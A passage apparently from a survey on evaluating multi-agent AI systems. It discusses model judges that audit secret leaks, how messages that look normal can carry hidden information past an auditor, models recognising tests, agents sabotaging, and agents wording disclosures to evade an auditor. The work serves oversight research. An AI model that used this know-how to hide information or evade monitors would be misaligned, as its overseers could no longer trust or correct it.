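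An evaluator looking for leaks in a game can avoid part of this problem because the environment holds the hidden state. A program can take a complete list of secrets from there instead of asking a model to find them, although recognising a reworded secret may still require a model.

Wang and Zhang also used three models to judge whether a disclosure had occurred and took the majority verdict. The judges' agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was high on the easiest cases, at 0.82 to 0.87, but only 0.61 to 0.71 on the best audited version. The auditor had removed the obvious disclosures, and those that remained were presumably harder to judge. No person had yet checked the verdicts, and models that agree may all be making the same mistake.

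*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, makes a related criticism. Researchers usually report how closely a model judge agrees with people, which doesn't tell an evaluator what kinds of fault it misses. The study recommends measuring the judge's errors and using them to correct the result. If the judge flags a fraction $f$ of transcripts, catches a share $s$ of the real violations and correctly passes a share $c$ of the clean transcripts, the corrected rate is

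$$r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

If the combined scanner flags 75% of the transcripts it should and passes 80% of clean ones, a flag rate of 22.75% implies a true rate of 5%. This correction is accurate only if those two figures hold for the agent being tested. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so an evaluator can't assume that rates measured on one agent apply to another. If the scanner passed 78% of a new agent's clean transcripts instead of 80%, the same flag rate would imply a true rate of only 1.4%. The paper recommends checking a random sample of the new agent's runs, and reporting a range of possible results where the earlier measurements don't apply.

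### Messages that look normal

An auditor could also compare an agent's messages with those of an agent known to behave properly. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that even a perfect match in message frequencies doesn't establish how much private information the messages carry.

In the four-door game, for example, if A uses the code, it sends 0 for two of the doors and 1 for the other two, so half of its messages are 0s. If A ignores the door and tosses a coin, half of its messages are also 0s. B learns one bit about the door in the first case and nothing in the second. An auditor who sees only the messages can't distinguish the two cases, however many games they watch, because the information lies in how the messages relate to the doors. Even an auditor who knows how often each message accompanies each correct answer to the task may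 be unable to tell whether the messages reveal other private facts.

An evaluator has an advantage over someone monitoring agents in real use, because the event log contains the hidden state for every message. With enough runs and a trustworthy record of both the messages and the hidden states, the evaluator can measure how the two are related.

The evaluator can also limit the information in advance by restricting the message format. A message with $K$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits. Pandey and colleagues prove a tighter limit for information that the task doesn't need. If the message should always equal the correct answer to the task, and differs from it with probability $\varepsilon$, then it carries at most

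$$h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2 (K-1)$$

bits about everything else the sender knows, where $h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$. With 16 possible answers and a 1% error rate, the limit is about 0.12 bits per message. If there are no errors, it is zero, because the message contains the answer and nothing else.

In the paper's experiment, an agent read an incident report and sent it to one of 16 destinations. After software reduced each message to the destination alone, the message could carry at most 0.028 bits about a private yes-or-no fact that was equally likely to be true or false. The receiver made the same decisions as it had with the full messages. Reducing messages this way suits a routing task, but in Werewolf it would remove the conversation that the evaluator wants to study.

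### Strict isolation or realistic conditions

The controls that make a log easy to interpret also make an evaluation less like the systems people use. *The Evaluation Differential* uses two relevant terms from measurement theory: construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended property, and ecological validity, which is whether its setting resembles real use.

Tight isolation makes a higher score easier to explain. If agent A's bit is agent B's only source of information about the door, a higher score means the pair used the bit better or got lucky. If the agents also share files, a search tool and notes from earlier games, B's success has many possible explanations, and the evaluator may not be able to tell them apart afterwards.

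The argument for looser conditions is that real teams of agents share these things. In the organisation that Zarov and colleagues trained, agents had a common file system, an archive and a message board, and each agent chose whether to receive a channel's posts in full, as short previews or not at all. Such a team may fail because an agent muted the wrong channel or relied on an old document. A test that gives each agent one private prompt and one narrow channel can't reveal either failure.

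Isolation can also reveal to a model that it is being tested, since the cues Santos-Grueiro describes include a lack of memory and a short list of tools. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that leading models often recognise evaluations. It cites a test of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to near zero. Artificial conditions may therefore have exaggerated the amount of sabotage, although that test changed the nudges as well as the realism.

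Evaluators can add realism by starting from records of actual use. The same paper describes evaluations in which a model continues real conversations with identifying details removed. The model suspects a test about as rarely in these evaluations as in ordinary traffic. But an ordinary conversation has no known hidden state, so an evaluator who wants to trace a secret would have to plant one, which may make the conversation less natural.

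A model's suspicion that it is being tested may sometimes be unavoidable. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute summarised tasks that staff had given to the coding agent Claude Code and ran them through their evaluation software, which helps to separate the effect of the software from that of the task. They point out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

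An evaluator can resolve part of the dispute by deciding separately what agents may share and what the harness records. The visibility rules can let every agent read a common archive while the harness logs each read. The score then describes a team with an archive, and the log shows where each fact came from. Running the same tasks without the archive would show how much it contributed, much as replaying Werewolf without discussion showed how much the discussion contributed.

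The strict version should come first when the claim is about an ability, such as communicating through a narrow channel, because a result from the loose version can't establish that claim. A claim about how a product will behave requires the loose version, and the strict version then mainly helps explain failures.

### What the records cost

Mohl and colleagues cite evaluations that use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens per task. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 0.4 to 4 gigabytes of text. Storing this much is cheap for one task, but the cost adds up over thousands of runs.

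Much of an observation log is repetition, because a harness usually sends a model the whole conversation with every request. An agent that makes 1,000 requests and adds 1,000 tokens each time sends about 500 million tokens, of which only 1 million are new. The harness can store each piece of text once and, for each request, record an ordered list of the pieces it contains and a hash of the full prompt. The evaluator can still reconstruct each prompt exactly.

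Reviewing the logs takes more work. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read just the 1 million new tokens. During the training of Avalon-M1, Zarov and colleagues audited 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Programs searched for suspicious behaviour, such as reading the grader's files, and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. The researchers also examined the three best sessions in each environment and confirmed every finding against the raw logs. These audits led to 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments.

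Checking the highest-scoring sessions is an efficient way to find leaks, because a useful leak raises the score. But it will miss a leak that helps a weak team reach an average score, and it can't show how common leaks are. Estimating that also requires a random sample.

The risk of publishing logs depends on whether their answers can be reused. Tan and colleagues could release all their transcripts at little risk because the quiz answers were random numbers that are useless in a new game. Wang and Zhang released their code but not the raw records of their runs. An auditor's written reasons need the same protection as the secrets. Wang and Zhang warn that these reasons describe what the auditor looks for, so an agent that read them could word a disclosure to get past it.

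If the logs have to stay private, the evaluator can publish a hash of them with the result and give the full set to an independent auditor. Anyone who receives the logs later can use the hash to confirm that they haven't changed since publication. Until then, other readers have to rely on the auditor.
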